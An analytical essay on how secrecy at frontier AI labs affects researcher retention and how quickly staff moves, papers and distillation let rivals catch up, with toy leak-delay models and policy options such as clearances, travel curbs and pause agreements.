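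The review may have mattered more to the less famous people in LeCun's laboratory. Six people told The Information that some members saw it as a new limit on their freedom. Those members had joined a group known for open research and, unlike LeCun, couldn't expect investors to fund a company because of their reputations. But Meta cut jobs in its AI division that same October, so a count of departures from the laboratory would mix people who left over the review with people Meta laid off.

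### Apple

Apple had let its AI researchers publish since 2016, but in 2025 there was a dispute inside the company over releasing models. Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's language models, reportedly wanted to release several of them openly, which would have shown outsiders what his team could do. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, reportedly refused, partly because a release would have revealed how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to run on a phone.

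Pang left for Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues followed. Meta reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years, far more than Apple was paying. Apple was also considering using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in Siri, which would have made his team's work less important. Given the size of Meta's offer, the refusal can hardly have been the deciding factor for Pang. It could have mattered more to colleagues who received smaller offers, because they could show a public model to their next employer.

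### Secretive labs that keep their staff

Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the argument that secrecy costs a lab its researchers. It has published little about training since its early years, yet it had the best retention of the four labs that SignalFire compared in 2025 and hired 22 people for each one who left that year. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said his employees were turning down Meta's offers even though Anthropic wouldn't match them, Fortune reported.

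The rising value of Anthropic's shares has given its staff a strong reason to stay, so its retention doesn't show that secrecy has no effect on whether researchers leave. Perhaps it would keep even more people if it published its training methods. But its success shows that other attractions can outweigh the drawbacks of secrecy, and that researchers may accept secrecy more easily if they agree with the reason for it. Anthropic explained its policy publicly in 2023, so people who disliked it could choose not to apply, whereas DeepMind changed its rules after people had joined, some of them because they expected to publish.

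Labs give researchers other ways to become known. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, lists among top researchers' perks the freedom to use X to post about their successes, criticise rivals and argue about AI. A post takes minutes and reaches investors and recruiters as well as scientists. It contains less evidence of skill than a paper, but a post may be enough for someone already known to have worked on a famous model.

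Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is a more extreme case. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that sharing research was useful for recruitment. In March 2023 he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. His new company has published almost nothing about its research since it began in June 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn. Candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before in-person interviews.

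Its employees therefore give up papers and some of the benefit of having a famous employer on their CV. The company still hired them. It could offer shares that investors valued highly and the chance to work with Sutskever, whose reputation comes largely from papers he published earlier. But it needed only 20 people, so it could choose those who don't mind secrecy.

Safe Superintelligence proves that a very secretive lab can recruit a small team, but whether it can keep one is unclear from public information. Nobody outside the company knows how many people have left. There is no public evidence that Daniel Gross went to Meta because of the secrecy. If less prominent staff have resigned because they couldn't publish, their profiles may not show that they ever worked there.

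### New companies that promise openness

If many researchers at frontier labs badly wanted to publish, start-ups could recruit them by promising to allow it, and several have tried. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which aims to build its models in the open. But when Antonoglou explained why he left, he said that he and Laskin believed in reinforcement learning and weren't sure Google would pursue it. He also thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training. A desire for openness doesn't seem to have been the main reason they left.

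Thinking Machines Lab promised in February 2025 to publish papers and code often. Co-founders still left for Meta and OpenAI, both of which offered more chips. A promise to publish may help a start-up attract people, but it can't replace computing power for those who want to train very large models.

Openness can also mean several things. A company may release a model's weights without explaining how it chose the training data, which does little for the researcher who chose the data and wants credit for it. A researcher who cares about publishing needs to know whether a start-up will let them put their name on a paper that explains the method, and whether it will keep that promise for longer than OpenAI kept its own.

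Jeff Dean has given a different reason for preferring a new company. He told The New York Times that his start-up, Discovery Loop, could make decisions that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", as Axios reported. He was talking about the freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, which is broader than the freedom to publish them. In 2023, Dean himself told Google's researchers to stop sharing their work.

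### Secrets kept from colleagues

A lab can also keep secrets from its own staff. This has a different drawback, because it affects their daily work and not just what they can show the outside world.

OpenAI developed o1 under a system called "information tenting". Only people cleared for the project, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it with the team, according to The Decoder. In shared offices, staff had to check who was listening or go elsewhere. The Financial Times reported these controls in July 2025, along with stricter vetting of staff. The security effort accelerated after DeepSeek released its rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not reacting to one incident.

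Some employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with because they had access to either everything or nothing, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who can all talk freely, which makes 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 / 2). If the lab divides them into ten sealed teams of ten, only 450 pairs remain, or about 9%. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would be useful. For example, an engineer who sees a strange drop in a model's score can't ask the person two desks away, on another team, who fixed the same fault last month.

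Secrecy between teams most hinders the sharing of negative results. If one of ten teams learns that an approach fails, the other nine may each repeat the work to find out. A lab that seals its projects off from one another therefore creates for itself some of the waste it wants its rivals to have. Managers who can see every project may notice the duplication, but they have less time to look at details and rarely know which small failure another team needs to hear about.

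Tenting can also hurt morale in ways that a ban on papers doesn't. A researcher who can't publish may still earn the respect of a thousand colleagues who understand the work, but if the project is sealed, perhaps only ten of them know about it. People without clearance can't tell whether there is a more interesting project elsewhere in the company, and they may take their exclusion as a sign that the company doesn't trust or value them.

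In return, a researcher who leaves knows less. The benefit depends on how many people go. Suppose each of the ten teams has one important secret, everyone on the team knows it, and leavers come from the teams at random. Without tenting, a single leaver could take all ten secrets. With it, a number n of leavers will on average take

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

of them. Three leavers take fewer than three secrets, but 20 take almost nine. By the rough estimate from Zeki's figures, about 21% of OpenAI's technical staff left in 2025, which would be 21 people in a lab of 100. At that rate, tenting would delay the loss of most secrets by months but wouldn't prevent it. It works better if the people on the most sensitive projects are also the least likely to leave.

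OpenAI finished o1 under these rules, months ahead of its rivals, so the restrictions can't have severely hampered its work. No report names anyone who resigned because of them. But they make mistakes more serious. Curi reported that OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Some researchers there had been openly criticising the company's policies. Colleagues who saw the dismissals as a warning may have become more careful about what they share, even with people allowed to know.

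### How to measure the effect

Comparing researchers at the same lab whom the rules affected differently would be a better test of how much secrecy matters than exit interviews, where people who leave for money may give a nobler reason. DeepMind's embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI, so it should have affected researchers in robotics or biology less. If secrecy drives people out, departures among generative AI researchers should have risen more after the rules changed.

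Zeki's data partly fit this pattern. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up a larger share of DeepMind's leavers than of its recruits, while the lab gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rivals also pay the most for people who work on language models, so higher pay would produce the same pattern.

Comparing DeepMind with a second lab can help separate the effect of secrecy from that of pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly exit rate for DeepMind's language-model researchers rose from 10% to 16% after the embargo, while the rate for its other researchers rose from 10% to 12%. The gap between the two groups grew by four percentage points. If the same gap grew by three points at another lab that hadn't changed its rules, and rivals were bidding just as hard for its researchers, only one point could be attributed to the embargo. A real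 study would need data on when each person resigned, what they worked on and what they were offered.

DeepMind could use its own records to better test whether blocking papers makes researchers leave. Some reviewers are bound to be stricter than others. If the lab assigns papers to them more or less at random, it could compare how many researchers resigned in the year after their paper went to a strict reviewer with how many resigned after theirs went to a lenient one. A higher rate in the first group would be good evidence that blocking papers makes people leave, because pay, morale and access to chips should on average be the same in both groups.

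Counting resignations would miss people who never applied. To measure secrecy's effect on recruiting, a lab could copy Stern and ask candidates with several offers what each employer would pay them and let them publish. Secrecy may well drive away more recruits than staff, since a new PhD can choose between employers without giving up unvested stock or leaving a team halfway through a project.

Without such data, the cases suggest that secrecy has caused a small share of recent departures from frontier labs, and that it affects some researchers much more than others. It probably matters most to people like Carlini, whose field other labs treat as publishable. Scientists who joined DeepMind or Meta's laboratory to do open research have a similar reason to leave, as do able junior researchers who aren't yet known for a major project. People who run large training jobs have the least to gain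 from leaving over secrecy, because no frontier lab would let them publish their best methods and few other employers have enough chips for them to use what they know.

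## How staff moves and publishing shorten a lab's lead

Secrecy seems to drive few researchers out of frontier labs, but many leave for other reasons and take the lab's methods with them. The harm to the lab depends on how soon a rival can use a method and how much the lab gains from having it to itself until then.

### How soon someone leaves

Suppose n people know a method, and each leaves for a rival at a rate of h a year. If they leave independently of one another, the chance that all of them are still there after t years is e^(−nht), and the expected wait for the first departure is

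1/(nh) years

If n people know a lab's secret method and each leaves independently at a constant rate of h a year, the first departure comes after 1/(nh) years on average. At a rate of 10% a year, that is 2.4 months with 50 people and a year with ten. If the lab also publishes the method after six months, the secret lasts until the first departure or the paper, whichever comes sooner. That takes (1 − e^(−nh/2))/(nh) years on average.

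| People who know the method | Expected wait for the first departure | Chance that nobody leaves in six months | Expected secrecy if the lab publishes after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 61% | 4.7 months |
| 25 | 4.8 months | 29% | 3.4 months |
| 50 | 2.4 months | 8% | 2.2 months |

Publishing a method after six months shortens the lab's lead only a little if 50 people know the method, because one of them will probably have left by then. It shortens the lead much more if only ten people know it. The table understates the effect of publishing, though, because a paper reaches every rival at once, while a departing researcher takes the method to only one.

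A rate of 10% is a reasonable guess. Zeki's figures imply that about 21% of OpenAI's technical staff and 7% of Anthropic's left in 2025. About 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same share of leavers from other labs join close rivals, the first person in a group of 50 would leave for a close rival after about 1.9 months at OpenAI and about 5.7 months at Anthropic.

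The weakest assumption is that people leave independently. Friends follow each other, and recruiters try to hire whole teams. If the 50 people always left in groups of five, the expected wait would rise from 2.4 months to a year, but the rival would get five people who already know how to work together.

A departure also may not spread the method, because the recruit may work on something else, keep quiet, or find that the method doesn't suit the new employer's models. If only one departure in four leads a rival to use the method, the expected wait for such a departure is 9.6 months, compared with 2.4 months for any departure.

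A company needs time to use what a recruit knows. Epoch AI points out that even if a company instantly understood a competitor's method, it would still need a new training run, which might take three months. Suppose the first person to leave the lab starts the new job after a month, and the team then spends two months rebuilding the method before that run. The leak delay, from the lab's discovery to the rival's working use, is then 8.4 months. Halving the number of people who know the method would add only 2.4 months, or less than a third, while a year of garden leave would more than double the delay.

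### What the delay is worth

If better methods make training r times as efficient each year, a lab that keeps its improvements to itself for T years has an advantage equal to

rᵀ times its rival's computing power

If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls threefold each year, a rival kept from a lab's methods for six months needs 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as much compute to match it. With equally good chips, the rival would need about 70% more of them. If the yearly fall is sixfold, the rival needs about 2.4 times as much compute.

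The threefold rate has some support. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient in the last part of that period as in the first. The midpoints of those two parts are about 20 months apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a harder mathematics test, the gain was elevenfold, or about 4.4-fold a year.

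*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes that efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. It argues that many improvements are adjustments for a particular set of chips or model size, which eventually reach a ceiling, while others come from better data. If that is right, a lab can't count on the same yearly gain indefinitely, and some of its improvements would be useless to a rival with different chips.

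The formula also assumes that the rival's methods don't improve during the delay. In practice, the rival's researchers find some of the same improvements, or different ones that are just as good. If they make its training 1.3 times as efficient over the six months, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3. Even the full 1.7 is small compared with the tenfold difference in computing power between some labs. If training efficiency triples each year, a lab would have to keep its methods secret for about two years to make up for having a tenth of a rival's chips.

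A six-month delay before rivals get a lab's methods would be worth far more if AI systems took over research and sped it up. If progress became ten times as fast, six months would contain five years of today's progress. The delay would then be worth 243 times the compute (3⁵) if efficiency now triples each year, or 7,776 times (6⁵) if it grows sixfold. These figures assume that efficiency could keep improving that far, that a shortage of chips for experiments wouldn't slow the research, and that rivals would still take six months to get the methods.

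### How far behind rivals are

Epoch AI has measured how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to catch up with closed ones. Between January and late May 2026 the average lag was four months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better than it. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

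Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed labs don't release all their best models. Its results for particular skills also suggest longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

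The lag has varied with the kind of advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. GPT-4 depended largely on a huge training run, which a rival can't repeat without the chips, while R1's basic method was simple enough to explain in a paper.

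A frontier lab's closest rivals are other closed labs. In Epoch's data for the end of May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores, so it isn't clear that OpenAI had any lead in released models.

Models can be close in ability even if one lab has much better methods, since a rival can make up for worse methods with more chips. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effects of methods and computing power. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. Across all the models, differences between companies account for 14% to 18% of the variation in scores, which they take as evidence of a "secret sauce".

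But that advantage comes from data, engineering and help from stronger models as well as secret methods, and it varies among a company's own models. Among models from the same developer, the most efficient tenth used their compute at least 41 times as well as the least efficient tenth. The study also treats each company's advantage as fixed for the whole period, so it can't measure how long a method stays exclusive.

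The best-known study of how quickly rivals learn a firm's methods is the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms in other industries. Mansfield found that rivals typically had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. Staff who changed employers carried some of it, as did suppliers, customers and engineers' informal contacts. AI labs' methods probably reach rivals faster, given how often their staff move, but no comparable survey of the labs exists.

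### What causes the lag

A four-month lag doesn't show how much staff moves contribute. Suppose each channel by itself would bring a rival a given method at some average rate, and the rival uses whichever arrives first. The expected delay is then

1/(rate from staff + rate from papers + rate from distillation + rate from independent discovery)

An average lag of four months means that the rates at which a method leaks through each channel add up to three a year. If staff moves account for 2.5 of the three, a lab that stopped them all would keep the method to itself for two years on average. If they account for only 0.5, it would keep the method for 4.8 months. The lag is four months in both cases, so a lab that knows only the lag can't tell whether keeping its staff would gain it 20 months or less than one.

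An academic team imitated AlphaFold 2 in about seven months, knowing the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. The team's system scored 80.3% on a standard contest measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team built it without DeepMind's full paper, which came out on the same day as the team's own, and, as far as is known, without a recruit from DeepMind. The roughly ten-point gap may indicate how much the missing details mattered.

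Anson Ho of Epoch reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea of reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though he makes clear that this is gossip. If it is true, Anthropic must already have been close, and may only have learned from the announcement which experiment to finish. OpenAI had probably completed o1 some time before announcing it, so the delay from discovery to copying was longer than two weeks.

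Distillation could account for much of the lag between open and closed models. Epoch roughly estimates that a lab would need several times as much compute without it, and finds that it explains how labs with few chips keep up more convincingly than copied methods do. Copying methods also helps leading labs, which can read DeepSeek's papers and hire people from smaller companies. Epoch also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If leaks gave them everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments.

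### Whether one lab could pull far ahead

If methods leak within months, no lab can get very far ahead through better methods alone. Bostrom thought this had a serious drawback, because the leader might be unable to pause. If every developer had the same algorithms, most of the differences between them would come from chips and data, and more developers would be close to the front. In his example, making an advanced system safe takes six months after it is otherwise ready. A lab nine months ahead could do that work and still finish first, but a lab four months ahead would have to choose between safety and its lead. A lab could face the same choice over a safety measure that makes its system slower.

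Bostrom also saw advantages in a close race, such as making one company less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But he thought a close race would make it harder to reach a world order that could settle global conflicts, and that having many independent developers could make a dangerous technology impossible to contain. He was writing mainly about deliberate openness, but his argument also applies to hiring, since he named the movement of staff and interns as another way for ideas to spread.

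Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, suggests that a leader may have more time to pause than its lead implies. In his model a follower's speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the share of the gap that leaked knowledge closes each month. In his example δ is about 0.106, and leaks at first supply 81% of the follower's progress. As the follower gets closer there is less left to learn, so it slows down. It starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With no research of its own it would halve the gap every 6.5 months and never quite close it.

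Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% from them, so none of these numbers is a measurement. The general point is plausible for methods that rivals can only copy. It is less convincing if the follower has many more chips, because the follower could pass the leader soon after learning its methods. When Gan assumes the follower has as much compute as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months.

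In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought it very unlikely. He expected progress to come from many small improvements spread over many organisations, and thought teams able to use each other's work would beat a team that worked alone. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter more, and that one project's discoveries might not fit into another's system. He argued that a self-improving AI might then pull ahead before anyone had time to copy it.

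Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. Nearly all the labs build on the transformer, so a method that works at one will probably work at another, and even an insight as important as o1's spread within months. But Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about what happens once AI does the research. The leader's advantage would then depend on whether leaks speed up as much as the research does. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the leak delay falls from six months to 18 days, the leader's advantage is still only a factor of 1.7.

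Some channels would probably speed up. A rival's own AI researchers could rediscover methods faster, and could test a stolen idea the day it arrived. But people won't resign, negotiate and move any faster, and journals won't review papers ten times as quickly unless they automate reviewing too. Staff moves and papers would therefore become less useful to rivals, relative to theft and independent discovery. A rival that was slightly late in automating its research might get little from theft or independent discovery either.

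*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives another reason why a hidden lead can grow. In its model of innovation races, people who can see the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to beat a solution they can't see. A recruit from the leading lab lets a rival see part of that solution, so the move can be worth more than the methods the recruit remembers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that a frontier company might keep its innovations from spreading, but argues that weaker models will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. Catching up eventually would matter little, though, if a lead of a few months turns out to be decisive.

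Aschenbrenner agreed that methods leak but thought the United States could stop the leaks. He wrote in 2024 that the labs did hardly any background checks and barely separated their projects, and that well-kept algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lab would need about two years of secrecy to gain a tenfold advantage and more than four years to gain a hundredfold advantage. No lab is known to have kept an important method secret for that long. His estimate is plausible mainly if research accelerates, which he expected within a few years.

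*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that governments restrict information only in a few extremely dangerous areas, because advances leak quickly. It cites DeepSeek's imitation of o1 as evidence that outsiders can work out an advance from very little information.

### If AI does more of the research

A lab that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to let them publish. It could also choose people who don't mind secrecy, as Safe Superintelligence seems to have done. And fewer people would know each method, so it would take longer for one of them to leave.

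The labs show signs of automating their work, but not yet of shrinking. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, while people still decide what to work on.

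Anthropic's workforce nevertheless grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Many of the new staff sell or support its products, but the company was also hiring researchers quickly. When research gets cheaper, a lab may at first do more of it rather than employ fewer people.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that automation could make the best researchers more valuable. Labs only have enough chips to run a limited number of large experiments, and two good researchers can't replace one who is better at choosing which to run. If that person directs many AI agents, a slightly better choice affects much more work.

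In the departure model, automation may therefore lower n, the number of people who know a method, but raise h, the yearly rate at which they leave. If n falls from 50 to ten and nothing else changes, the expected wait for a departure rises from 2.4 months to a year. If rivals respond with bigger offers and h triples to 30%, the wait is only four months. Each of the ten would also know more than each of the 50 did.

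A rival lab can't hire away an AI agent, but someone could copy it. An agent that records every experiment also leaves a searchable archive of negative results, which used to be scattered among many people's memories. Relying on agents would therefore make a lab less vulnerable to resignations but more vulnerable to the theft of a single set of files.

A lab with strong research agents can also keep them internal, where rivals can't use or distil them. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected a public release. But those interviewed also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including the wish to earn money from the models, insiders who leak milestones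 and a culture of boasting. Automation reduces the need to attract recruits by publishing papers, but labs still need to impress investors and customers.

### What companies, states and coalitions can do

A company can limit how many people know a method, give them stock that vests slowly and, in London, put them on garden leave. It can't stop a researcher in California from changing jobs, and it can't safely agree with its rivals not to recruit each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s. The US Justice Department sued them in 2010, and in 2015 they settled a lawsuit by their employees for $415 million.

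The American government could protect the most important methods more strongly than a lab can, by classifying them and requiring a security clearance to work on them. People with clearances could still change employers, as engineers at defence companies do, but revealing a classified method to anyone not authorised to know it would be a crime. The threat of prison would deter people more than a lawsuit that their former employer would probably lose. The ban would also cover casual conversations at parties, where trade secret law is rarely enforced.

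Clearances would make it harder to staff a lab, however. They normally require American citizenship, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. Some of them have since become citizens, but a strict rule would still exclude many and might send them to a competitor abroad. Researchers with clearances would also need government approval to publish anything. And clearances sometimes fail. Klaus Fuchs passed the security checks to work on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, then gave the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949.

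China has gone further in restricting researchers' travel. In 2025, authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, certain people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose these people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer.

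The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September China's government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

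It isn't clear how many researchers the approval system covers, because the reports on it rely on unnamed people and the ministry responsible didn't respond to questions. The system probably makes it much harder for American labs to recruit those researchers. But a researcher can still take a method from DeepSeek to Alibaba without leaving the country, and the system doesn't affect what DeepSeek explains in its papers. It mainly limits the spread of tacit knowledge and unpublished work abroad.

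It may also backfire. Both newspapers point out that engineers who want an international career may now go abroad earlier, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. They would take less knowledge with them, but China would lose any discoveries they might make later.

A coalition of labs or allied countries could combine its chips and researchers and get further ahead of everyone else. Bostrom thought that a large coalition with a big lead might have enough slack to accept a slower but safer system. Members would also no longer lose anything when a researcher moved from one to another. But if five labs with 50 people who knew each lab's methods pooled those methods, 250 people would know them all. If 10% of them left for outsiders each year, the coalition could expect the first departure after about two weeks, compared with 2.4 months for each lab alone. To get back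 to 2.4 months, it would have to cut the yearly rate to 2%. A coalition that included all the attractive employers might well achieve that, but its researchers would then be unable to leave for better pay or more freedom to publish.

Rival states could also agree to pause and give up some of their secrets. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would stop frontier development for five years, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and both sides would make their research transparent. Gan calculates how long such an agreement could last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarts, the less time it needs to catch up. In his example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation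 would last almost 32 months.

Letting researchers travel and change jobs could make it easier to monitor for secret training projects, since such a project would need many researchers and any one of them could reveal it. Travel bans and lifelong secrecy rules would remove that check, though they would also protect each country's methods.
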